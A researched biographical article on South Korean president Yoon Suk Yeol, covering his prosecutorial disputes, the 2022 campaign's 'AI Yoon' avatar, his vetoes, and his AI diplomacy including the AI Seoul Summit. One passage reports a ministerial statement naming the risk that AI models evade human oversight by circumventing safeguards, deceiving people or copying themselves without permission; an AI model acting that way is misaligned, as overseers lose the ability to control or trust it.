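# Yoon Suk Yeol: prosecutor general and president of South Korea

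## Yoon's career as a prosecutor and the dispute over prosecutorial independence, 1994 to 2021

Yoon Suk Yeol, born in Seoul in 1960, was South Korea's prosecutor general from 2019 to 2021 and its president from May 2022 until April 2025, when the Constitutional Court removed him for declaring martial law. In February 2026 a court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. He had never held elected office before the presidency, which he reached because of a dispute over who may give orders to prosecutors. South Korea has since tried to settle that dispute by abolishing the prosecutors' office he led.

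### Prosecutors, ministers and presidents

South Korean voters directly elect a president for a single five-year term. The National Assembly, a single chamber of 300 members, passes laws and can impeach officials, which means formally accusing them. The Constitutional Court, which does not try criminal cases, then decides whether to remove them from office. An impeached president is suspended until the court rules.

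South Korean prosecutors held an unusual amount of power. In many countries the police investigate a crime and a prosecutor decides whether to take it to court. Korean prosecutors could do both. They opened their own investigations, directed the police in others, and were the only officials who decided on indictments. Moon Jae-in, the liberal president from 2017 to 2022, set out to reduce this power. USALI's *South Korea Reins In Its Powerful Prosecutors* recounts that he created a separate Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials (CIO) and limited the investigations that prosecutors could conduct directly. KLRI's *Prosecutors' Office Act* (2020), the text in force in December 2020, still allowed prosecutors to open cases on significant corruption, economic crime, elections, the defense industry and offenses by public officials, which cover most of the offenses for which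 a politician might be investigated.

Prosecutors were under the justice minister, a political appointee, and the president, who appointed both the minister and the prosecutor general. Under Article 8 of the Act, the minister supervised prosecutors in general but could give orders on a specific case only to the prosecutor general. A minister who wanted a case dropped therefore had to go through the prosecutor general, who might refuse in public. Article 12 gave the prosecutor general a single two-year term, so obliging the government could not win reappointment.

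Under Article 7, prosecutors had to follow their superiors' direction but could object to an order on a specific case. Politicians also had ways around Article 8. Presidents customarily brought prosecutors into the Blue House, which was then the presidential office, and used them to steer political investigations.

That system ended on 2 October 2026. *Korea abolishes Prosecutors' Office after 78 years* (Jung, 2026) describes the new one, in which a Prosecution Service decides on indictments and argues cases in court, while the police, the CIO and a new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency investigate. Prosecutors can ask investigators to do more work on a case but cannot force them to. The title of prosecutor general remains in use.

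### The cases that made Yoon's name

Yoon studied law at Seoul National University. In 1980 he took part in a student mock trial of Chun Doo-hwan, the general who had seized power in a coup, and called for Chun to be imprisoned for life. Fearing arrest, he then left Seoul for Gangwon Province. He received his bachelor's degree in 1983 and a master's in 1988. He failed the bar exam eight times before passing in 1991, and started work at the Daegu prosecutors' office in 1994, in his thirties.

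He soon became known for pursuing well-connected people. In 1999 he drove the arrest of the police intelligence chief, who was influential in the government of the day, on bribery charges. Fellow prosecutors called him single-minded and predicted that he would never rise, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Rise and fall of Yoon Suk Yeol, the prosecutor president* (2024). After about a year at a private law firm, he returned to prosecution work and prosecuted aides of the liberal president Roh Moo-hyun over illegal campaign funds. In 2006 he arrested and indicted Chung Mong-koo, the head of Hyundai Motor Group, over a slush fund. He later arrested and indicted the elder brother of Lee Myung-bak, a conservative president, for alleged breaches of the political funds law.

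The case that made Yoon famous began in 2013, when he led a team investigating whether agents of the National Intelligence Service had posted comments online to help the conservative Park Geun-hye win the 2012 presidential election. He wanted to charge the agency's former head under the election law. His superiors took him off the case after he arrested and searched agency staff without first reporting to his superiors. On 21 October 2013 he told an Assembly hearing that he had come under pressure to stop. He also said, "I do not pledge loyalty to any person," a sentence Koreans still quote (quoted in Asia Economy's *President-elect Yoon Suk-yeol, May You Restore Collapsed Justice*).

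The ministry suspended him for one month, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, or three, according to Kang's *Uncompromising prosecutor's crusade to bring back justice* (2022). He was then given posts without a title in Daegu and Daejeon. The punishment had some legal basis, since Article 7 required him to follow his superiors, but liberals regarded him as a hero. One admirer, the law professor Cho Kuk, wrote on Twitter that Yoon's line about loyalty would stay in his heart for a long time, according to Asia Economy's *Former Justice Minister Cho Kuk Supported Yoon Seok-yeol in 2013*.

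Yoon returned in December 2016 as lead investigator for an independent counsel, Park Young-soo, who was examining abuses of power by President Park Geun-hye and her confidante Choi Soon-sil. The team arrested and indicted the Samsung heir Lee Jae-yong for bribery, and Park Geun-hye, Choi and Lee all went to prison. Moon Jae-in won the election that followed the president's removal, and in May 2017 he appointed Yoon to head the Seoul Central District Prosecutors' Office, the most important in the country. Under Yoon, the office charged two former presidents, Park Geun-hye and Lee Myung-bak, along with three former intelligence chiefs, a former chief justice and more than a hundred other former officials and executives.

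Almost all of these targets belonged to the political camp that had just lost power, which fits a pattern that predates Yoon. Prosecutors cleared Lee Myung-bak of all charges before he became president and charged him with bribery and embezzlement only after he had left office.

### Independence from whom?

The *Opinion on Independence, accountability and ethics of prosecutors* (2018), from the advisory Consultative Council of European Prosecutors, defines prosecutors as independent when they are free from unlawful interference in their duties and from political pressure of any kind. This applies to both the service as a whole and each prosecutor in it, so a superior who suppresses a case can breach that independence, as can a minister. It also binds prosecutors themselves, who should avoid commenting on pending cases or behaving in ways that make them look partial.

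This leaves open who should correct a prosecutor who abuses the job. *Prosecutorial Independence in Comparative Perspective*, a study of the Korean case, distinguishes a Continental European style, in which a professional hierarchy holds its own members to account, from an Anglo-American style that relies on democratic accountability. Korea's prosecution service had Continental origins and was taking on some Anglo-American features. Yoon's term as prosecutor general became a fight between these two styles, and each side called the one that suited it "independence" or "democracy."

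Yoon and Moon were on good terms at first. When Moon appointed Yoon in July 2019, he urged him to investigate powerful people without fear of the consequences. The Democratic Party welcomed the appointment and the main conservative party opposed it, but within weeks both had reason to reverse their positions. Moon had chosen Cho Kuk, a close aide and a leading advocate of cutting prosecutors' powers, as justice minister, and Yoon's prosecutors opened an investigation into Cho's family. On 6 September 2019, the day of Cho's confirmation hearing, they indicted his wife, Chung Kyung-sim, on charges of academic fraud to benefit the couple's daughter. Cho took office but resigned in October.

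By indicting Chung on the day of her husband Cho's hearing, prosecutors involved themselves in the Assembly's decision, whatever their motive. But the wider case had substance, since courts eventually convicted both, with final sentences of four years for Chung and two for Cho.

In a second investigation, closer to Moon, prosecutors alleged that the Blue House had intervened in the 2018 Ulsan mayoral election to help Song Cheol-ho, a friend of Moon's. They indicted Song and others in January 2020. More than five years later, the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Song and Hwang Un-ha, a co-defendant who had become a lawmaker, Financial News reported.

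Cho's successor, Choo Mi-ae, moved against Yoon at once. On 8 January 2020 she replaced 32 of his key aides without asking his opinion first, although the Act required her to. She also used her Article 8 power to remove him from a case in which a prosecutor close to him was accused of colluding with a reporter from the broadcaster Channel A. At an Assembly hearing in October, Yoon argued that the minister is a politician and that if the prosecutor general were the minister's subordinate, "investigation and prosecution would all be subject to political command," in Asia Economy's translation. His critics asked whether he was refusing democratic control. Asia Economy's *Minister's Investigation Command and Prosecution Reform* reports that the ministry read Article 8 as a comprehensive power that even allowed it to exclude the prosecutor general from a case.

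Yoon overstated his position under the text of the law. Article 8 plainly let the minister direct him on specific cases, but it did not let the minister bypass him and direct the prosecutors below him. Choo next tried to remove him, which raised the separate question of whether the minister had that power.

### The suspensions of November and December 2020

On 24 November 2020 Choo suspended Yoon and requested disciplinary proceedings, something no minister had done to a sitting prosecutor general. Her most serious charge was that Yoon's office had compiled a file on judges in major political cases, including those against Cho and over Ulsan. According to *5 allegations made by Choo Mi-ae for suspending Yoon Seok-youl*, she said the file covered the judges' past rulings, families and pastimes, and whether one belonged to a particular judges' society. Prosecutors protested that the suspension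 violated the service's neutrality and independence, as Jung (2020) reported in *Prosecutors protest justice minister's suspension of top prosecutor from duty*.

The Seoul Administrative Court halted the suspension on 1 December. It found that Yoon would suffer harm that a later victory could not repair, because barring him from all his duties amounted in practice to dismissal. It did not decide whether Choo's charges were true. According to Choi, in *Chief Judge Jomiyun Rejects All Claims from Minister Choo Mi-ae's Side (Comprehensive)*, the judges reasoned that prosecutors belong to the executive and must accept the minister's supervision, but that a prosecutor general who obeyed blindly could not keep the service neutral. The minister's control therefore had to stay at the minimum needed for legal order, human rights and democratic control. The judges also held that letting a minister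 use discipline to fire a prosecutor general would defeat the purpose of the fixed term. On the same day the ministry's own inspection committee advised against the suspension.

Choo went ahead, and on 16 December a disciplinary committee found against Yoon on four counts and suspended him for two months. Hankyoreh's *Moon approves 2-month suspension of Yoon Seok-youl* (2020) reported that Moon approved the penalty and Choo offered her resignation. Eight days later a different panel of the same court stopped this suspension too. The main defect was in the votes on Yoon's challenges to several committee members for bias. The law required a majority of the seven-member committee to be present for each vote, but each time the challenged member left the room and only three people voted. The court held that these votes were void, and so was the penalty.

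The court's ruling on the charges was less favorable to Yoon than the headlines were. The court rejected the finding that he had compromised his neutrality by telling the Assembly that he might serve society after leaving office, calling the committee's reasoning speculation. But it called the file on judges "highly inappropriate" and sought more evidence about it (Choi 2020, *Disciplinary Reason Found to Be False and Procedural Defects Recognized*). Moon apologized to the public for the confusion.

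The full lawsuit took three more years. In 2021 a trial court upheld the suspension. It accepted the charges over the judges' file and over obstruction in the Channel A case, and said the misconduct could have justified dismissal. In December 2023 the Seoul High Court reversed this, again on procedural grounds: the minister had taken part where the law disqualified her, the votes lacked a quorum, and the committee had refused Yoon's request to question witnesses. Asia Economy's *Court Cancels Disciplinary Action of '2-Month Suspension' Against Prosecutor General Yoon Seok-yeol* covers both judgments. By then Yoon was president, so the ministry defending the suspension was part of his own government, which makes the victory somewhat less impressive.

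Yoon resigned on 4 March 2021, nearly five months before his term was due to end, as the Democratic Party prepared to take away prosecutors' remaining investigative powers. A poll in January had already put him ahead of every other possible candidate for president.

### Resistance or politics

Yoon's defenders have a good case. He investigated liberals and conservatives, whether or not they were in office, and his career suffered for it in 2013. In 2020 a government that his office was investigating tried to remove him, and judges found that it broke the rules in doing so. By the European definition, he withstood unlawful interference.

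Critics doubt Yoon's motives. Kim, in *7 Years Ago Called 'Righteous Prosecutor' Park Beom-gye*, quotes a Democratic Party lawmaker who had admired Yoon in 2013 but by October 2020 thought that "the person has changed." Yoon's conduct seems to have changed little, since he defied those above him both times, but his defiance hurt different people. A more serious charge is that he served the prosecution itself. As prosecutor general, he acted most forcefully against a government that was cutting prosecutors' powers, and The Diplomat's *South Korea Is Spiraling Toward a Polarized Justice System* (2024) attributes his rise to the presidency to his opposition to those cuts. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2022) faulted both sides, saying that governments manipulated prosecutors and that prosecutors pursued vendettas against officials who opposed them. That seems about right, and proof of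 either abuse would not rule out the other.

The acquittals give the critics some support, though an acquittal is weak evidence that a prosecution was politically motivated. Besides the Ulsan defendants, Samsung's Lee Jae-yong won a final acquittal in July 2025 on all 23 charges in a separate merger and accounting case that Yoon had helped to build. According to Asia Economy's *Hong Junpyo on Jay Y Lee's Acquittal*, the conservative politician Hong Jun-pyo blamed "political prosecutors."

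A more direct allegation surfaced in September 2021, when Yoon was already running for president. In the weeks before the April 2020 Assembly election, Son Jun-sung, an intelligence officer at Yoon's headquarters, had allegedly used Telegram to send draft criminal complaints to Kim Woong, a candidate for the main conservative party, so that the party would file them. This would have given prosecutors an outside complaint to act on. The targets, named in Asia Economy's *Son Junseong Acquitted in 'Prosecution Complaint Orchestration' Case*, came from the ruling camp: Choi Kang-wook and Hwang Hee-seok of a smaller party allied with the Democratic Party, and Rhyu Si-min, who chaired a foundation in memory of Roh Moo-hyun. Yoon denied any involvement.

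The CIO prosecuted Son, and in January 2024 a trial court sentenced him to a year in prison for leaking official secrets and other offenses. The appeal court acquitted him because nobody had proved that he sent the files to Kim, and on 24 April 2025 the Supreme Court made the acquittal final.

The Assembly had meanwhile impeached Son. On 17 July 2025 all seven judges of the Constitutional Court voted to keep him in his post. They found no clear link between Son, Kim and the party, and no evidence that Son controlled how anyone used the complaints. But they did find that he had breached his duty of political neutrality by sending photographs of the complaints, along with court judgments showing real names. They held that he had used state authority for the benefit of "specific groups such as the prosecution," as translated in Financial News' *Constitutional Court Unanimously Dismisses Impeachment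 of Son Jun-seong in 'Prosecution Service' Case* (2025). Yoon was not a party to either case, and neither the acquittal nor the impeachment ruling settled what he knew.

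## The 2022 election and governing without a parliamentary majority

Yoon resigned as prosecutor general in March 2021. He had a national following, mostly among conservatives, but did not belong to a party. The main conservative party, the People Power Party, had lost the presidency in 2017 and had nobody who polled as well as he did. He announced his candidacy on 29 June 2021 and joined the party a month later.

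### The nomination and the presidential race

Yoon was a clumsy campaigner. He spoke in favor of a 120-hour working week, and cited the economist Milton Friedman to argue that poor people should be allowed to buy substandard food at lower prices. In October he said many people thought Chun Doo-hwan had done well in politics, apart from the coup and the bloody suppression of the 1980 Gwangju uprising. Yoon, who as a student had demanded life imprisonment for Chun, apologized twice.

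Yoon's main rival, Hong Jun-pyo, had been the conservative candidate in 2017 and gained on him through the autumn. The party combined its members' votes with polls of the general public, and on 5 November it announced that Yoon had won by 47.85% to 41.50%. Members preferred Yoon by about 58% to 35%, while the public preferred Hong by about 48% to 38%. Yoon therefore owed the nomination to the members of a party he had joined three months earlier, who seem to have valued his fight with Moon's government above experience. Two days after winning, he promised to pardon Park Geun-hye and Lee Myung-bak, the former presidents his office had charged.

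Yoon campaigned on deregulation, growth led by private companies and a return to nuclear power, which Moon had been phasing out. He also pledged to abolish the Ministry of Gender Equality and Family. He said structural sexism no longer existed in South Korea, a position that appealed to young men who resented feminism.

The Democratic Party nominated Lee Jae Myung, a former provincial governor. Six days before the vote a centrist candidate, Ahn Cheol-soo, withdrew and endorsed Yoon. On 9 March 2022 Yoon won by 48.56% to 47.83%, the closest margin in the country's history. (In 2026 a court convicted him of making false statements during the campaign.)

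### AI Yoon

The campaign also used "AI Yoon," an openly labelled digital double of the candidate. Party leader Lee Jun-seok planned it in November 2021 for campaigning in the regions, as Park reported in *The Second Silk Pouch is 'AI Yoon Seok-yeol'*. It first appeared on 6 December in a video at the launch of the campaign committee. The party meant to show such clips on vehicle-mounted screens in places Yoon could not visit, according to Nam (2021) in *Presidential candidates' computer-generated avatars heat up debate*.

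Yoon recorded about 20 hours of audio and video in front of a green screen, speaking more than 3,000 sentences. DeepBrain AI, a Seoul company, used the recordings to build an avatar with his face, voice and accent. Voters submitted questions on a website, and every day for two months the campaign team chose one and scripted the avatar's reply, according to *AI for President*.

The AFP report *Deepfake democracy* (2022) describes the team behind the avatar, three people in their twenties and thirties led by Baik Kyeong-hoon. They wanted to reach young voters who got their news online. Their brainstorming sessions could take as little as half an hour. Early scripts dealt with policy, while later ones covered Yoon's favorite karaoke songs and mocked his opponents. When a user asked whether it would save Moon or Lee Jae Myung from drowning, the avatar wished them both good luck. Seven million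 people visited the site.

Opponents called the avatar a kind of fraud. Ko Sam-seog, a former member of the broadcasting regulator who worked for Lee's campaign, said even a small company expects job applicants to attend the interview. He thought the party wanted to hide Yoon's slouching and verbal fillers. Choo Mi-ae, the minister who had suspended Yoon in 2020, warned of "digital dictatorship." Kang reported in *Failed Even at Reading Scripts, Now AI Emerges* that a party spokesperson replied that she should also look into the rumor that reptilian humanoids rule the world. Baik defended the avatar more seriously, arguing that politically correct statements would never have drawn such a response and that the political establishment was too slow for a fast-changing society. The election authorities, undecided in December, later allowed AI candidates if campaigns labelled them clearly and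 did not spread misinformation. Two weeks before the vote, Lee started using an avatar too.

The labelling addressed the complaint that viewers might mistake the avatar for Yoon, but it did less about the content of the scripts. When Yoon faced claims that he had accepted gifts of fruit from a construction company while a senior prosecutor, the avatar joked that he was not "beholden to persimmons and melons." His campaign later had to admit that he had accepted some gifts. The avatar's team chose which questions it answered, so they could avoid the follow-up questions a candidate might face after making that joke in person.

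*AI for President* credits the avatar with helping Yoon into office but cites no study of its effect. Yoon moved ahead of Lee among voters in their twenties while the videos were popular, but he was also courting young men with his position on gender, and nobody has separated the two effects. South Korea has since restricted AI-generated campaign material, and the authorities recorded 10,510 cases during the 2025 presidential election, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026).

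### How the deadlock worked

Yoon faced an opposition-controlled National Assembly from his first day, because the Democratic Party had easily won the April 2020 legislative election. He became the first South Korean president whose opponents controlled the Assembly for his whole time in office. He also had little bargaining power because he was unpopular, with an approval rating that had fallen to 24% by August 2022.

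The opposition majority in the Assembly could pass any ordinary bill, but Yoon could veto it. Overriding a veto required two-thirds of the votes, as The Korea Herald (2024) explained, and the opposition fell short of that. Yoon had vetoed eight bills by early January 2024, fourteen by the end of May and twenty-four by October. He vetoed another on 26 November, according to Asia Economy's *The 25th Vetoed Bill Since Yoon's Inauguration*.

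Some of these bills concerned ordinary policy, such as one that would have required the government to support victims of home rental scams. The Assembly passed it on 28 May 2024, and Yoon vetoed it and three others the next day, according to The Korea Times' *Yoon vetoes 4 contentious bills* (2024). The Assembly's term ended that day, which left no time for a second vote.

Yoon and the Assembly fought most bitterly over special counsels, independent prosecutors whom the Assembly creates by law for a single case. One bill would have appointed a special counsel to investigate the first lady, Kim Keon Hee, over alleged stock manipulation. The Assembly passed three versions, which Yoon vetoed in January, October and November 2024. Another bill followed the death of Chae Su-geun, a Marine corporal who drowned in July 2023 while searching for flood victims. Its special counsel would have examined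 suspicions that the Defense Ministry and the presidential office had interfered in the military's inquest, according to Daum News' *Yoon vetoes special counsel bill to probe young Marine's death*.

The opposition could also impeach officials, which Yoon could not veto. A simple majority of the Assembly's members can impeach a minister or a prosecutor, which suspends the official at once. In February 2023 the Assembly impeached the interior minister, Lee Sang-min, over the crowd crush that killed at least 158 people in Seoul's Itaewon district the previous Halloween. The Constitutional Court unanimously reinstated him in July, after he had been suspended for more than five months. The court later counted 22 impeachment motions between Yoon's inauguration and December 2024, though some never came to a vote.

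The president cannot veto the budget, but the Assembly cannot raise spending without the government's consent, so a hostile majority can only cut. In late November 2024, the Democratic Party cut about 4 trillion won in committee from a proposed budget of 677 trillion won. At about the same time, it moved to impeach the head of the state audit agency and senior prosecutors. Yoon later cited this deadlock to justify martial law.

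### Policy with and without the Assembly

Yoon struggled to carry out the parts of his domestic program that needed legislation. He could not abolish the gender equality ministry without the Assembly's approval, so it survived. He asked for a cut in the top corporate tax rate from 25% to 22%, and the Assembly compromised on a cut of one percentage point in every bracket. Such compromises became rarer later.

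Yoon achieved more where he could act without parliament. In 2022 his government set up a bureau within the interior ministry to oversee the police. Officers protested that it threatened their political neutrality, much as Yoon had once argued that the justice minister threatened the neutrality of prosecutors. Yoon called the protest a "serious breach" of discipline.

Yoon also had more freedom in foreign policy. His Indo-Pacific Strategy of December 2022 tied South Korea more closely to the United States and its partners. South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labor, and in 2023 Yoon eased the long dispute with Japan by having a Korean foundation pay them instead. Critics at home called this a surrender. He dropped Moon's conciliatory approach to North Korea, and in June 2024 he suspended a 2018 agreement meant to reduce military tension.

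Yoon also needed no vote in the Assembly to raise medical school admissions. On 6 February 2024 he announced that medical schools would admit 5,058 students a year from 2025, up from 3,058, the quota since 2006. Trainee doctors began walking out on 20 February. Their associations argued that more graduates would not fix the shortage of doctors in rural areas and would widen the gap between city and country. The government called the walkout illegal collective action and declared a health emergency at the highest level. It later settled for a smaller increase in 2025, and after Yoon's removal it returned the quota for 2026 to 3,058.

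### Who was to blame

The government argued that the Democratic Party passed bills it knew Yoon would reject. Daum News' *President Yoon casts 19th veto of term, nixing contentious media bills* reports that Yoon's office called the veto of four public broadcasting bills "unavoidable" because they lacked social consensus. According to Daum News' *Yoon vetoes special counsel bill to investigate first lady*, his office considered the investigation of the first lady politically motivated because prosecutors had already examined the case for two years under Moon. The Marine bill also let the opposition alone recommend candidates for special counsel.

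Critics compared Yoon's use of the veto with that of earlier presidents. Roh Moo-hyun had vetoed six bills, Lee Myung-bak one, Park Geun-hye two and Moon none, according to Daum News' *President Yoon exercises his right of veto on special prosecution acts*. A party founded by Cho Kuk, the former justice minister, compared Yoon's 24 vetoes in half a term with the 45 that Rhee Syngman, the country's first president, issued in 12 years. The party argued that Yoon was infringing on the Assembly's power to legislate, according to Asia Economy's *President Yoon's Veto Blocked... Joguk Hyuksindang to File Constitutional Review Request*. These totals alone are a poor guide, because a president whose party controls the Assembly has little to veto. Moon's party, for example, held a large majority for his last two years.

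The vetoes that protected Yoon's own circle are harder to defend. He was the first president to veto investigations into himself and his family. Lee Myung-bak, by contrast, had faced a special counsel over a private residence. Yoon's complaint about the opposition choosing the counsel was also awkward, because in 2016 opposition parties alone had nominated Park Young-soo, the independent counsel whose investigation of Park Geun-hye restored Yoon's career.

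The opposition also deserves some of the blame. The European Democracy Hub's *South Korea's democracy both resilient and fragile* treats frequent impeachment motions and politicians who put party loyalty above democratic norms as signs of fragility. Suspending officials on charges that the court then rejects obstructs a government, whatever the merits of each case.

The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which rates democracies on a scale from 0 to 1, made a broader criticism. South Korea's score fell from 0.73 in 2022 to 0.60 in 2023, and its rank fell from 28th to 47th, according to figures collected in Asia Economy's *International Assessments of South Korean Democracy*. The institute's *Democracy Report 2024* put the whole decline at 0.195 and attributed it to Yoon's "coercive measures to punish members of the former Moon administration" and attacks on gender equality. The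 report did not mention the vetoes, and it still classed the country as a liberal democracy.

The explanation for the large drop in South Korea's score is weak. The passage on the country wrongly dates Yoon's election to 2021, and it supports a remark about earlier "abuse of power" with a single news article from November 2020, the month Choo suspended him. The score had also risen under Moon, when Yoon himself was prosecuting the previous government's camp.

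The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2025* moved South Korea down a category, to electoral democracy. Fabio Angiolillo, one of its lead authors, told Asia Economy that martial law was the decisive turning point. But *Democracy Report 2026*, which removed South Korea from the list of countries becoming more autocratic, dated the end of the decline to 2023, before martial law.

### The April 2024 election

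The Assembly election of 10 April 2024 gave Yoon a chance to end the deadlock, but his party lost badly. The People Power Party won 108 of the 300 seats and the Democratic Party won 175. Cho Kuk's new party took 12, and three went to a party founded by Lee Jun-seok, who had planned AI Yoon and then fallen out with the president.

After the defeat, the leader of the People Power Party resigned and the prime minister offered to, but Yoon changed little. On 9 May he again rejected special investigations of his wife and of top officials, and the Democratic Party's floor leader, Park Chan-dae, said he "does not seem to have learned the lessons" of the defeat, The Korea Herald reported. In September Yoon skipped the new Assembly's opening ceremony, the first president to do so since 1988. His office complained that the Assembly made too many demands for special prosecutors and impeachments.

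The opposition now controlled the Assembly until 2028, beyond the end of Yoon's term. With all 300 members voting, it needed 200 votes to override a veto and had 192. Impeaching a president also took 200 votes, so the opposition could impeach Yoon if eight members of his own party joined it.

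## Yoon's AI and digital policy and the AI Seoul Summit

Most of Yoon's AI policy took the form of speeches, summits and committees. The Assembly could block his bills, but it had little say over these. The main part that needed legislation, a general law on AI, passed only after the Assembly had suspended him.

### The "new digital order"

On 21 September 2022, ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Yoon spoke at New York University about a "new digital order." In the speech, *Keynote Address by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the Digital Vision Forum*, he argued that digital technology should expand freedom, but would become "a controlling power" if "might and self-interest" governed it. He asked for equal access to data, help for poorer countries and a framework of "voluntary norms." He hardly mentioned AI, except to say that it would live alongside humans and change the nature of work.

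ChatGPT made AI policy more urgent. In June 2023 Yoon met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in Seoul. The Korea Times reported that Altman asked South Korea to reduce regulation of AI products and help set international standards, and that Yoon agreed the world needed standards to prevent side effects.

On 21 June, at the Sorbonne in Paris, Yoon proposed an international organization to write digital norms, preferably led by a United Nations agency. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Declares Paris Initiative*, he also wanted information about risks to be disclosed immediately, and said that violations of the rules should be illegal and meet "strong sanctions." This went well beyond the voluntary norms of the year before, though he did not say who would impose the sanctions. His spokesperson gave a more practical reason for the plan, saying that an international body would at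 least keep South Korea from being at a disadvantage.

The UN did not set up such a body during Yoon's presidency. The closest it came was the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, in which UN members, including South Korea, committed to creating a scientific panel on AI that can inform governments but has no power to punish anyone.

### The Digital Bill of Rights

Yoon returned to New York University in September 2023 to present the Digital Bill of Rights, which his government issued four days later. His *Keynote address by President Yoon Suk Yeol* (2023) explained its five principles:

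- **Freedom:** AI should respect human dignity and must not become a tool of discrimination. People who struggle with digital technology should get help, and those who express themselves online should respect the rights of others.
- **Fairness:** everyone should have an equal chance to compete and innovate, with fair access to data and fair payment for those who invest in producing it.
- **Safety:** technology should not endanger individuals or society. Information about risks should be disclosed promptly, and a regulatory system should respond to them.
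- **Innovation:** governments should support talent, research and infrastructure, and remove ineffective regulations.
- **Solidarity:** countries should agree on common norms and help those with poor digital access.

Park Yun-kyu, a vice minister of science, hoped that lawmakers and companies would treat the charter somewhat as courts treat the constitution, according to Lee in *Gov't hopes 'Digital Bill of Rights' will set global standard*. The comparison is weak because the charter has no legal force, whereas South Korea's Constitutional Court can strike down laws that violate the constitution. The charter also gives little guidance on hard cases. For example, a company could cite the fourth principle against a safety rule that a regulator could defend by citing the third. The science ministry did plan to form a team to propose AI legislation.

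### Which risks Yoon named

Yoon's warnings changed little between speeches. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, he said by video link that disinformation could "threaten democratic systems such as elections" and that the digital gap was worsening the economic gap, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023). He spoke about AI and democracy again in March 2024, when Seoul hosted the Summit for Democracy, an international meeting started by the United States.

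Yoon's concern about elections seems somewhat inconsistent with the rest of his career. His own campaign had used an AI avatar of him, though it was openly labelled, and he later cited unproven claims about election computers to justify martial law. The Assembly took the most concrete step against election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio. In December 2023 it banned their use in campaigning during the 90 days before a vote.

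Yoon did not mention humans losing control of AI, or AI causing a catastrophe, in his two New York speeches or his opening remarks in Seoul. The "controlling power" he feared in 2022 was technology serving powerful interests rather than a system escaping its developers. Few heads of government talked about loss of control in 2022, but the omission was more noticeable by the Bletchley summit because the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had raised the possibility in a speech the week before.

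But his government signed documents that went further than he did. The Bletchley Declaration, which South Korea joined, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. In September 2024 Seoul hosted a summit on military AI, where 61 countries endorsed a plan that included keeping AI from helping non-state groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

### The AI Seoul Summit

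South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Yoon and Sunak chaired an online session for leaders on the first day, and ministers met in person in Seoul on the second. China took part in the ministers' meeting but signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement.

The Seoul summit added innovation and inclusivity to Bletchley's focus on safety. In his *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon said that safety would limit AI's harms and protect democracy. Innovation, through "free and open research and development," would drive growth, and inclusivity would let people benefit wherever they lived and whatever they earned. He and Sunak had also written an article in which they called for global standards to prevent a "race to the bottom" and told governments to avoid excessive regulation of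 startups, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Joint Op-Ed Ahead of AI Seoul Summit*.

South Korea also had an industry to promote, since it makes memory chips and has its own large AI models. Daum's *Korea, Britain to co-host global AI safety summit this week* quotes Yoon's science secretary, Park Sang-ook, as hoping the summit would "lay the foundation for leapfrogging into an AI G3 country," meaning one of the world's top three in AI.

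Ten countries and the European Union signed the Seoul Declaration, which calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals." An annex set out plans for an international network of AI safety institutes, government-backed bodies that test AI systems and study their risks. The institutes would coordinate their research and might share information about models, test methods and incident reports.

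Sixteen companies signed a separate set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments, covering the most capable general-purpose models. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them, along with South Korea's Naver and Samsung and China's Zhipu. The companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and the threshold at which a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that threshold.

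On the second day, 27 countries and the EU agreed to a ministerial statement that directly addressed the danger Yoon had not mentioned in his speeches. They recognized that a model might "evade human oversight" by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They also named a model's help with chemical or biological weapons as a severe risk. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

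### Did the wider agenda dilute safety?

Critics said the Seoul summit gave up what had made the Bletchley summit distinctive among the many international meetings on AI. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said the criticism had "some merit" and noted that attendance was down. But it credited the summit with turning the safety institute, a British and American idea, into a cooperative effort among many countries.

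The summit's documents mostly count against the criticism. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) collects the full texts. Six of the ministerial statement's thirteen paragraphs on the three goals concern safety, as do the only tasks with a target date, which are the work on risk thresholds and the final version of an international scientific report. The paragraphs on innovation and inclusivity mostly support things few governments oppose, such as AI education and energy-efficient chips. The summit therefore seems to have added topics without taking much attention away from safety.

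The criticism fits the later summits better. French officials had already told CSIS that safety would be one of five topics at their summit, which was held in February 2025 and ended without the shared thresholds ministers had hoped for. Seoul set a precedent for a broader agenda, but France had its own reasons for wanting to discuss investment, so it would be unfair to blame Yoon.

A more damaging objection is that these promises were not binding. Geoffrey Cain, a writer on Chinese surveillance, told The Washington Times (2024) that companies' voluntary pledges would not solve "a problem as enormous as this one." There was already evidence for his view. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before release, but by late April 2024 three had not given Britain's institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit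 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The record after Seoul was somewhat better. Naver published a safety framework the following month, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, around the time of the French summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks before Seoul, so the commitments mainly spread an existing practice to other companies. Each company still chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

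### Third place and the research budget

At home Yoon talked about AI mainly as a race. In April 2024 he promised to make South Korea one of the world's three leading AI nations, with $6.94 billion of government investment by 2027. On 26 September he launched the Presidential Committee on AI at the Seoul hotel where the program AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He chaired the committee, which included thirty members from outside government and ten of ministerial rank. One of its five subcommittees dealt with safety and trust.

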